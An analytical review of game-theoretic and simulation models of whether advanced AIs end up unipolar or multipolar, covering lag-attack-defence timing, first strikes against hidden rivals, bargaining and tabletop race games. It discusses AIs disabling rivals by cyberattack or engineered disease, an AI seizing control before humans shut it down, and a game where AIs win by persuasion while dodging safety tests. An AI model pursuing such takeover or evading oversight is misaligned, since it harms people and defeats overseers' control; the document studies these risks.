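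Nobody knows the real durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability. The first needs only a guess about how the three durations rank. In four of the six possible rankings, the attack must come first, because either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. In their example, the lag lasts months, attack and defence take days, and defence probably takes about half as long as attack.

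| Order, longest first | Outcome | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact figures | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact figures | 0.04 |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the chance of a unipolar outcome. The chance could be higher because lag and defence together may exceed the attack time even when neither does alone. Orders in which the lag is longer than the attack account for 0.91 of the 0.92, so the result depends almost entirely on the guess that leads last months and attacks take days.

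The second method gives each duration a probability distribution. If lag, attack and defence times are independent and normally distributed, L + D − A is also normally distributed, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is the chance that this sum is above zero. In one example, the mean lag is 60, the mean attack time 6 and the mean defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. L + D − A has a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a unipolar outcome is practically certain. In the other example, the mean lag is 15, the mean attack time 30 and the mean defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. L + D − A has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003.

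Both answers are so extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. Doubling the standard deviations for lag and attack time in the second example, from 3 to 6, would raise the chance of a unipolar outcome from 0.3% to about 8%. A standard deviation of 6 is still a modest amount of uncertainty for events that nobody has observed.

### How long would each step take?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence would probably take longer than attack, and that the lag might also be longer than the attack. They base the claim about defence on computer security research. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. If a system has a hundred flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker found. If each side finds 99, the attacker has still almost certainly found the one the defender missed. The defender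 gains the advantage only after finding nearly all the flaws, which favours defenders with very large resources. Developers could shorten an AI's defence time by finding and repairing flaws before they release it.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues the opposite, because a rival needs only enough power to resist, and resisting usually takes less time than dominating. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, but it still did not gain control of the world. However, the United States chose not to use its four-year monopoly on the bomb to disarm the Soviet Union, so the example may show more about whether a leading power wants to attack than about how long an attack takes.

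Having more projects shortens the lag between the leader and the rest, while a sudden jump in capabilities could leave everyone else far behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive lead is less likely than supporters of racing suppose. A very advanced AI might easily dominate opponents who have only today's systems but fail to dominate those whose AI is only slightly less advanced. Current security also cannot prevent a state from stealing a model's weights, so a competitor with enough skill could catch up by theft. In the timing model, theft would cut the lag almost to zero, but this would save the second AI only if defence is quicker than attack.

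Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest limiting the AIs' access to resources, which would slow attack and defence but leave the lag unchanged. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader's attack succeeds one day before the defence is ready. If attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack needs 150 days and the defence is ready after 126, so the second AI survives. This works only when attack is slower than defence. If attack is faster, slowing both by the same proportion increases the leader's margin.

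### When is an attack worth it?

A leader that could win might still prefer not to attack. In the next version of the model, each AI compares the expected value of its options. Let V be the value to the leader of attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when pV + (1 − p)F > N, that is, when p > (N − F)/(V − F).

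Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and peace is worth 50. If a failed attack is worth 0, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 50%. If failure is worth 49, it attacks when the chance is above about 2%, because failure is almost as good as peace. If failure is worth −100, it attacks only when the chance is above 75%.

If an attack fails, other AIs could retaliate against the attacker or refuse to trade with it. Trade sanctions hurt more when AIs have different strengths and gain a lot from exchange, and more AIs can impose them when there are more rivals. But no ordinary penalty will deter a leader that is nearly sure to win. With a 92% chance of success, peace is the better choice only if failure is worth less than −525 on the same scale.

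The other approach is to make victory less attractive compared with peace. Designers could cap how much an AI values achieving its goals, or make it care much less about the distant future, so that it loses little by sharing the world. If victory were worth 100, peace 90 and failure 0, the leader would need a 90% chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think changes to what AIs believe and value may be more feasible than changes to the durations. Such changes require developers to control an AI's goals, which is much of what makes alignment hard.

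The second AI has a simpler choice. It should defend if it expects an attack and has any chance of completing its defence in time, because being disabled is far worse for it than any other outcome. The model assumes that defending takes almost nothing from the AI's payoff. If defending reduces the payoff by more, it is worthwhile only when the reduction is less than the chance of an attack, times the chance of being ready in time, times the value of surviving. With a 50% chance of attack, an 8% chance of being ready and a survival value of 50, the second AI should give up at most 2 points to defend itself.

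Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack and the second AI will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty. If the second AI could see an attack coming before choosing what to do, the leader would also have to consider that its preparations would prompt a defence.

### When either side can attack, and when there are more than two

The model so far gives each AI a fixed role. If either can attack, the second AI's attack succeeds only when L + A < D, because the attacker is now the one that is behind. The second AI also risks the leader striking first, while it is undefended. It will therefore usually defend, unless it is very confident that the leader will not attack.

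The leader can now choose to defend, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it will still attack, since a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. That is plausible only because the model ends after one round. In a longer conflict, a leader that had spent its time on a failed attack might have no defence ready when its rival retaliated. A leader unsure whether it was ahead would have another reason to defend.

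Each additional rival makes total victory harder, since the leader must satisfy A < L + D for each one. The leader may also have to divide its resources, which lengthens each attack, and there are more AIs that might attack it. If it has a 92% chance of defeating each rival, independent of the others, its chance of defeating all of them is 66% with five rivals and 43% with ten. If victory is worth 100, peace 50 and failure 0, it would attack eight rivals but not nine.

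If the rivals share the same weaknesses, however, one method of attack might work on all ten, leaving the leader's chance of success near 92%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend a varied population, in which an attacker has to prepare a different attack for each design.

An outcome also counts as multipolar if the leader defeats most of its rivals but not all of them. If it disables eight of ten, for example, three AIs are left, including the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that such partial victories might be attractive in themselves, particularly if the leader can remove its most dangerous opponents.

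The model estimates how likely a unipolar outcome is, and it applies equally to aligned and misaligned leading AIs. Measures that stop a hostile AI from disabling its rivals would also stop an aligned AI from disabling hostile rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that anyone who thinks a single AI is safer should reverse their recommendations.

### Does the shape of takeoff matter?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the pace of takeoff affects whether one project wins, because the gap between projects grows if progress starts slowly and then speeds up. In his example, an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leading project is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point at which it supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it, and only three months to do the rest. The leader becomes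 strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before the second project reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

In the simple timing model, the lag is six months whether progress is steady or sudden. Whether an attack succeeds depends only on whether a defence is complete, not on the relative strength of the two AIs. Yet Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also say that more advanced AIs would have shorter attack and defence times. If the leader is far more capable when it attacks, its attack time should be shorter than the second AI's would be, and even a complete defence may not stop it. The model can't represent either effect as long as both AIs have the same attack and defence times.

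Bostrom's example depends on progress speeding up sharply after the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, calls the argument for a relatively fast takeoff one of the book's most controversial and does not find it convincing.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that the model could account for relative strength with a probabilistic contest function, a standard tool in the economics of conflict that converts each side's resources into a chance of winning. They mention two forms, where C₁ is the computing power the leader uses in the conflict and C₂ is the amount the second AI uses. The leader's chance of winning could depend on the ratio, as C₁^m/(C₁^m + C₂^m), or on the difference, as 1/(1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))). The constants m and k set how strongly an advantage affects the result.

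The choice between them matters a lot once the AIs start to grow. In the table, the leader starts with 20 units, the second AI starts with 10, m is 1, and k is 0.1.

| Resources of leader and second AI | Leader's chance, by ratio | Leader's chance, by difference |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: 20 and 10 | 67% | 73% |
| After each gains 90 units: 110 and 100 | 52% | 73% |
| After each doubles three times: 160 and 80 | 67% | 99.97% |

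If the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' strength, the leader's advantage shrinks when both grow steadily by equal amounts and stays the same when both double at the same rate. But if it depends on the difference in strength, doubling at the same rate soon makes the leader almost unbeatable. Whether Bostrom's claim is right therefore depends on the contest function and the growth pattern. Nobody knows which contest function would describe a war between AIs, and it could vary with the weapon.

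### Can a lead grow faster than a coalition?

A lead of a few months gives a much larger advantage when capability grows quickly. If capability doubles every d months, an AI that is l months ahead is 2^(l/d) times as capable as the next AI. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes a year, 4 times if it takes three months, and 64 times if it takes one month.

Very short doubling times require AIs to improve themselves quickly, and some steps are hard to speed up. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader six months ahead completes only one or two rounds of improvement before the next AI begins. New chips and power supplies take months or years. But an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around it much faster than the model itself.

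Growth will also slow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and rivals can then close the gap even if the leader never makes a mistake. Current evidence on whether this will happen is indirect and mixed. Under the scaling laws that describe how models improve with more training, equal gains require ever larger increases in computing power. Computer chips, by contrast, improved exponentially for decades.

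A leader must also be able to use its intelligence to disable its rivals before they catch up. The quickest method is probably a cyberattack that deletes a rival's weights or quietly corrupts its code. An engineered disease aimed at the people who run other projects might take weeks or months to prepare. Buying up chips or winning political power to ban competitors would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

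Gradual progress does not rule out domination. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues this by analogy with historical cases, though he treats the analogy as one argument among many. A leading AI could outgrow its rivals without attacking them if larger AIs grow faster. Human organisations become less efficient as they expand, partly because their members pursue private interests and communicate slowly. An AI made of many cooperating copies might avoid much of that loss of efficiency.

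The main obstacle for such a leader is a coalition of its rivals. If strengths add up, a leader four times as strong as each rival would lose to any five of them, while a leader 64 times as strong would lose only to a coalition of 65 or more. Players of strategy games often combine against whoever is ahead, which can stop an early leader from winning. But they can usually see who is ahead and talk to each other immediately. The rival AIs would have to notice the danger and agree on a response before the leader was ready to attack.

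Coalitions also require a kind of trust that the timing model excludes. If AIs cannot make reliable deals, each member has to worry that the leader will tempt the others to defect or that an ally will turn on it after the victory. The timing model leaves out alliances, so it may exaggerate the leader's chances. But anyone who argues that coalitions would keep the world multipolar also has to explain why the leader could not make a deal with its rivals.

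### Is one aggressor enough?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not apply their model to conflicts between AIs and humans. Humans have no takeoff or lag, and a war to disempower them would look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Saklakov starts with humans and then extends the argument to several AIs.

Saklakov starts with a game between one AI and one human authority, assuming that each side knows the other's incentives. The humans can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by seizing control, the humans cannot safely trust it, so they try to shut it down. The AI expects this and has no reason to cooperate. If the AI would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can last. Saklakov also includes the case in which the AI is exactly indifferent. Peace is then fragile, but it is still an equilibrium in the usual sense because neither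 side would gain by abandoning it.

Saklakov then conjectures, without proof, that one AI with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise a world of many. Its attack would force others to react, and the conflict would spread. Two misaligned AIs might also race to overpower humans to gain an advantage over each other. Even two aligned AIs might fight if their goals differed slightly or they needed the same scarce resources. If the conjecture is correct, lasting peace probably requires every advanced AI to expect to lose by fighting, which is as demanding as the rule that all of them must be aligned.

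However, an AI doesn't have to be aligned to expect to lose by fighting. In Saklakov's earlier example, control was worth about 99 steps' reward before costs, and cooperation about 50. If a failed takeover is worth nothing and rivals reduce the chance of success to 30%, fighting is worth only about 30 steps' reward, so even a selfish AI should cooperate. A balance of power could therefore meet the conjecture's condition for peace, but it would have to keep meeting it as the AIs' strengths changed.

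### What if the AIs could make a deal?

The timing model assumes that AIs cannot bargain. This is one of its most important assumptions, because war destroys things that both sides could have shared. In the standard argument, which Goldstein sets out, two parties fight over resources worth 1, the first wins with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the resources. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the first party and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second. These add up to 1 − d, so there is always a range of divisions, of width d, that both parties prefer to war.

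If the leader has a 92% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the leader can expect war to leave it with 73.6% of the original resources on average, and its rival can expect 6.4%. Both do better with any deal that gives the leader between 73.6% and 93.6%. A weak AI could therefore survive with a small share if it could trust the leader to keep the deal.

Private information can stop the parties from agreeing on p, and a changing balance of power can also prevent a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the second AI has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards, and the leader's chance of success would probably stay the same or grow. A deal can also fail if the leader expects to become weaker. Suppose a leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today but expects only a 5% chance next year, because a rival is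 about to overtake it. Each year there are resources worth 1 to divide, and a war now would settle who gets both years' resources but destroy a fifth of them. War now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to the leader. The rival can offer everything this year, but once it is stronger next year, it can offer as little as 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which is what war would then be worth to the leader. The total of 1.04 is less than 1.12, so the leader attacks.

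Slower changes leave more room for compromise, because the parties can adjust the terms over time. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in AI capabilities and about deals that shift the balance of power. A right to self-improvement, for example, would make an AI stronger and better able to demand more later. Trade could help if the leader gained more from continuing to trade than from conquest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

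If AIs could make unbreakable agreements, the number of independent powers could fall. The AIs might build a shared successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, or place all their weapons under its control. Many AIs would still exist, but they would act as one, and they could become a singleton without a war and without any of them having an initial lead.

If ten equally strong AIs merged in this way and only one was aligned, human interests might get roughly a tenth of the weight. That could be plenty if the other AIs wanted things humans can spare, but far too little if they wanted to use the whole Earth. A majority might also make a binding deal and disable the rest. In the two-AI example, if the weaker AI were the aligned one, it could get as little as 6.4% of the resources, because the leader would need to offer only slightly more than its rival could expect from war.

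## How do hidden rivals change the outcome?

In the basic timing model, the leading AI knows that it is ahead and can see its only rival. A real AI might not know how capable its rivals are, whether it is ahead of them, or whether it has found them all. Researchers have modelled each kind of ignorance separately. Ignorance often makes the parties more cautious if they cannot make deals, but if they can, it may start a war that disclosure would have prevented.

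### Not knowing how capable a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first AI, where the danger is an accident, not an attack. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

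The range of capabilities, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which will often decide the race if capabilities run from 0 to 2, but much less often if they run from 0 to 8.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team would gain by changing its precautions alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

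| Range of capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when the level of precautions is s = µ/(en), and if that is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues thought this kind of ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when laboratories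 knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among the players of a race game. But in the model, a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. If every team knows every capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. The leader's level of precautions is the gap between them divided by the enmity e, so with full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80%. The top two teams are close together much more often than all the teams are weak, so when µ is large, disaster is more likely if the teams know each other's capabilities.

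Adding teams raises the risk when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, and when they know everyone's. If teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams raises the risk when µ is small but slightly lowers it when µ is large, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help. This supports having fewer developers, but it doesn't address how many AIs the winner should run.

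Their warning about openness does not hold in every case. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 42% if both know everything and 56% if each knows only its own capability. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their race between two states, each state's chance of winning follows the difference form of the contest function described earlier, with c − s in place of computing power. A constant m sets how decisive a small lead is. The race is a coin toss when m is 0 and gives the same result as the older model when m is very large.

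Disclosure has two opposite effects. Two states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while two that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, openness is riskier only when m is above about 6. The race is never riskier when states don't know even their own capability than when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each side's precautions then partly protect its rival, which weakens the incentive to take them.

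Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and quickly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented that build-up. But South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it rather than test it.

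Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own system and could warn others about it. A competitor can partly infer from the warning how advanced the laboratory is, and may speed up in response. More advanced laboratories lose more from this, so they keep quiet more often. If laboratories warn others only to reduce the risk of a shared accident, the warnings they choose to give lower that risk on balance. Paying laboratories to warn can remove this guarantee, because they may then give warnings that do more to speed up rivals than to prevent accidents.

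### Not knowing whether one leads

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leading AI usually attacks and the second AI usually defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead will be more inclined to defend. Because it may be behind, its own attack is less likely to succeed and it is more likely to be attacked. If it has spent its time preparing a strike, it will have no defence when the leader attacks.

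They handle this formally by letting the lag be negative. An AI might be certain that it and its rival are six months apart but think there is only a 50% chance that it is ahead. It then gives equal weight to lags of plus and minus six months, and works out its chances in each case.

How much this uncertainty restrains an AI depends on the payoffs and on the chance that a defence is ready in time. Suppose the AI values victory at 100, survival alongside the rival at 50 and destruction at 0. The rival attacks if it is ahead and defends if it is behind, and either side's defence has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If the AI leads, attacking is worth 75 on average and defending 50. If it trails, attacking is worth 0, because the rival strikes first, and defending is worth 25 on average. The AI should therefore attack only if it is more than 50% sure that it leads.

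If survival is worth 90 instead of 50, the AI should attack only if it is more than 90% sure that it is ahead. But if there is only an 8% chance that a defence is ready, it should attack unless it is at least 92% sure that it is behind. So doubt about who leads does little to prevent attacks in the case where the timing model gives the leader its greatest advantage.

Extra rivals strengthen the effect. An AI that doesn't know its rank among ten has only a 10% chance of being first, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a single completed defence protects against all attackers. They recommend making AIs less certain of their position, and are fairly confident that this would not make humans less safe in other ways. But it could be difficult, because developers would have to hide their systems' capabilities from rival AIs while showing them to regulators and outside safety researchers,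 and an AI that badly wanted to know its position could spy.

### Not knowing that a rival exists

An AI that leads every rival it can see may still have rivals it hasn't detected. The best-known argument about undetected rivals comes from science fiction. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), a civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once, because it can't be sure what the other intends or will become. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) asks how this argument changes if a third party may be watching. Ten of the sixteen treatments of the choice to strike first that Dam examined assume that the agents know everyone involved. The sample is informal, so the proportion may not hold for the wider literature.

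A few earlier writers did include witnesses. Dam cites Korhonen, who in 2013 multiplied the probabilities of four conditions that must all hold for an attacker to escape punishment, including that no undetected civilisation retaliates. An attacker that is 95% certain of each condition still faces a 19% chance of punishment.

In Dam's model, an agent V has located another agent, U, nearby. V can strike U, collaborate with it or do neither, and it keeps to that choice through a first step and n later ones. V wants to survive as long as possible, so it compares the number of steps it can expect to survive under each choice. It can never be certain that it has found every other agent. An unobserved agent might attack V, strike U or help V, and its action may depend on what V did.

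In the main example, U is a known aggressor that will attack V in every later step. In a step without an attack, V survives with probability a = 0.9. Each attack by U destroys V with probability 0.99, and each strike by V destroys U with probability 0.9. Over two later steps, if nobody else acts, V sees 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so the margin in favour of striking, m, is about 0.72 steps.

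Now suppose that hidden agents destroy U immediately whatever V does, then attack V if it struck and protect it if it did not. In the worst case for striking, V loses almost a(n − 1) steps by having struck, which is 0.9 in this example. If w is the probability that a hidden agent acts, striking gains m with probability 1 − w and loses up to a(n − 1) with probability w. It is therefore certain to be the better choice, whatever else V believes, only if

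w ≤ m/(m + a(n − 1)).

That threshold is 0.445 for the aggressor. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every course of action, as long as V doesn't already know that the alternative would destroy V. The table shows how the threshold for striking the aggressor changes with the number of later steps.

| Later steps | Hidden agents may help V | Hidden agents never help V |
|---|---|---|
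| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls to 0.039 only because a hidden protector could make V's survival almost certain. Without help, V has at best a 90% chance of surviving each step, so it can expect to last only about ten steps, however long the horizon is. With that protector it could last two hundred, so missing out on the protection would be a huge loss. If help could raise the chance of surviving each step only to 95%, Dam's formula would give a threshold of about 0.30 over two hundred steps.

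### What this does and doesn't prove about first strikes

Dam's results show that any argument for a first strike, restraint or collaboration based only on the visible rival depends on the unstated assumption that nobody else is likely to act. They do not show that striking first is a mistake, and Dam writes that they "recommend no course". In Dam's example of collaborating with a trustworthy partner over sixty later steps, the threshold is 0.459, or 0.85 if no hidden agent would help.

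The threshold applies to the chance that a hidden agent acts, which may be much lower than the chance that one exists. It is also a worst-case threshold: above it, some belief about the hidden agents would make another choice better, but V may have no reason to hold that belief. If the hidden agents would do the same thing whatever V did, and would never help V, striking the known aggressor would remain at least as good as any other choice, however likely they were to act.

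Hidden agents can even make a strike safer. In one of Dam's examples, a strong attacker that can make only one attack has already located V. If V strikes U, which is harmless, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, which attacks V first and usually fails. The strong attacker thinks V may already be gone, so it uses its attack elsewhere. On average, V survives for 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived, but it disproves the claim that an open roster always favours peace.

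Distance also matters because it delays any reply. Over six later steps, the threshold for striking the aggressor rises from 0.398 if a hidden agent can reply at once to 0.768 if no reply can arrive before the fifth step. A delay that long is possible between civilisations many light years apart but unlikely between AIs on the same computer network.

If an AI were considering an attack on its last visible rival, the hidden agent could be a secret military project, a stolen copy of a model, or a system that had concealed its abilities. The attack might reveal the AI to all of them. Even if the attack succeeded, the AI would have a strong reason to search for surviving rivals and place everyone under surveillance. Dam's result may give the AI less reason to hold back than this suggests, because Dam's agent cares only about survival. An AI with some other goal could accept a shorter expected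 life for a better chance of achieving it.

### When disclosure brings peace

Ignorance has often been a protection so far, but it can also lead to conflict. In a well-known 1995 paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon argued that private information is one of two main reasons why rational states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose two parties can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. With even odds, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But if each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

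War can break out even when both parties agree on their relative strength. Suppose both know that the odds are even, but the first does not know whether fighting would cost the second $10 or $40. The most the first can demand without risking war is $60. A demand for $90 succeeds only if the second party's costs are high, and otherwise leads to a war worth $30 to the first. If the first party thinks high costs are more than 50% likely, it does better on average by demanding $90 and risking war.

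In both examples, the parties would avoid war if they shared what they knew. Fearon argues that they don't because each has a reason to lie. A weak party gains concessions by seeming strong, and a strong one may conceal its strength so that a first strike will work. The other side knows this and ignores statements that a bluffer could make just as easily. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary dismissed such warnings as "blustering". Actions that a bluffer would be less likely to take, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they can themselves raise the risk of war.

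Disclosure makes war less likely if the parties can reach a bargain and rely on each other to keep it. If they can't, the stronger party may learn from the disclosure that an attack would succeed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this condition, and they assume that AIs will not bargain when they advise keeping them uncertain.

The information must also be believable. AIs might be able to prove their strength by letting each other inspect their code or weights, whereas states cannot open their intentions to inspection. But the inspection could expose a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

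Fearon's other reason for war is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both reasons to states racing to build superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more serious. If so, transparency would do little to prevent war without some way to enforce agreements. Much of Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could enforce them, but the most dangerous period may come before a singleton exists.

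### Simulations of hidden and visible agents

CosmoAgent was an early attempt to simulate these choices with language models. In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 run imaginary civilisations, each of which began as pacifist, militarist or isolationist. In every round, a civilisation divided its effort between military power, technology, production, consumption and storage. It could also offer cooperation, mobilise or launch a war of annihilation. A second language-model agent checked that each civilisation's decisions fit its outlook. The further apart two civilisations were, the more rounds they took to exchange information.

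Militarists attacked weaker civilisations once they found them, and Xue and colleagues conclude that humanity would be wise to stay quiet. However, they had programmed militarists to always attack weaker civilisations, so the simulation could hardly have shown anything else. They also report no survival rates for civilisations that hid or for those that did not. Fiction may have influenced the models too. One militarist civilisation was called Three Body, after the series of novels that includes *The Dark Forest*, and it justified its arms build-up by referring to "this dark forest universe".

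Two other findings are more informative because they depended less on fixed rules. First, isolationists stayed hidden and watched their neighbours for a while, then approached the ones that seemed weak or peaceful. Second, delayed information changed many decisions. With GPT-4, 62% of militarists' public actions and 21% of pacifists' differed from those in the version without delay. When militarists had only old information about a civilisation that seemed at least as strong as they were, they prepared for war before attacking, which gave the other side time to arm or find allies.

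Dam describes two simulations from 2026 that treat visibility more carefully, though neither uses language models. In Tan's model, civilisations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, and nearby observers become more hostile after an attack. Tan finds that the Dark Forest emerges only under some conditions. In Ou's model, any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else, and Ou also proves that striking becomes less attractive as the number of possible witnesses grows. Tan's attackers consider only how their target might retaliate, so witnesses cannot deter them as they could deter Dam's agent. There still seems to be no experiment that hides one AI agent from the others and changes nothing else.

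Recent experiments with language models have instead varied what agents know about partners they can already see. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested trade, bargaining and auctions, and found that the effect of full disclosure depends on the model. In trade, it lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains but raised GPT-6 Luna's. In bargaining, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 made more balanced offers with full information but reached much less balanced outcomes. Agents can therefore identify a good deal through disclosure and still fail to agree on it, even without a threat of war.

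Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested communication in a game that could end in war. In each period, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game in war. An agent did best by attacking while the others did nothing, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Across four language models and 80 games per version, 65% of two-agent games ended in war. With three agents, 81% did, partly because there was one more agent that might attack. When two agents could exchange non-binding messages, only 42.5% of games ended in war.

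The agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and nearly all the wars broke out in the first. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from agents that held back before they had read any messages, perhaps because they expected to be able to talk. It is much less clear whether the messages themselves conveyed anything believable about the other agent's intentions, so the result does not clearly contradict Fearon's argument that announcements that are easy to make change nothing.

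## What happens in simulated races between laboratories and states?

In the timing and conflict models, the modeller decides at the start which AI is ahead. A simulated race begins with several developers whose choices determine who takes the lead, so it could show how often power ends up with a single winner. Most of these simulations test how an outcome comes about but don't test whether it is safe.

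### Races with human players

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build "radically transformative" AI. Some players act for the United States or China, and others for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules a year later, with cards, dice and facilitators. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that facilitators oversaw over about four years.

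Several patterns recurred. Races made the game world less stable, and players tended to divide into blocs along national lines. Because AI development required so much computing power, a few players had most of the control over its direction, while governments and the public were always catching up with the previous generation of systems. Supply chain disruptions slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and they also caused instability. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

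The facilitators described the gains as all going to "winners", in the plural, which would suggest a world of a few blocs more than one dominant AI. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe patterns and do not appear to count how many games ended with a single AI or developer in control, so the games give no estimate of how likely a unipolar outcome is.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstates the evidence when it presents the project as confirming fears that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The designers gave the players rival roles and a prize to compete for, so the rules created the race, though they did not dictate how players responded to it. Even those responses are limited evidence, because the same small group designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and the players had nothing real to lose. The finding about cooperation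 is probably more useful, since players could have reached a good ending without cooperating but rarely did.

Another tabletop exercise adds a player who controls the AIs and draws their goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. One participant described two sessions. In the first, an unusually competent and worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an American side that was ahead and did not much fear a takeover. China also had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence.

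The AIs in the second session won largely by persuasion. Everyone with power needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used each conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The American laboratories' safety tests missed the problem because they looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs avoided. But the AIs' persuasiveness was an assumption of the game, and the participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

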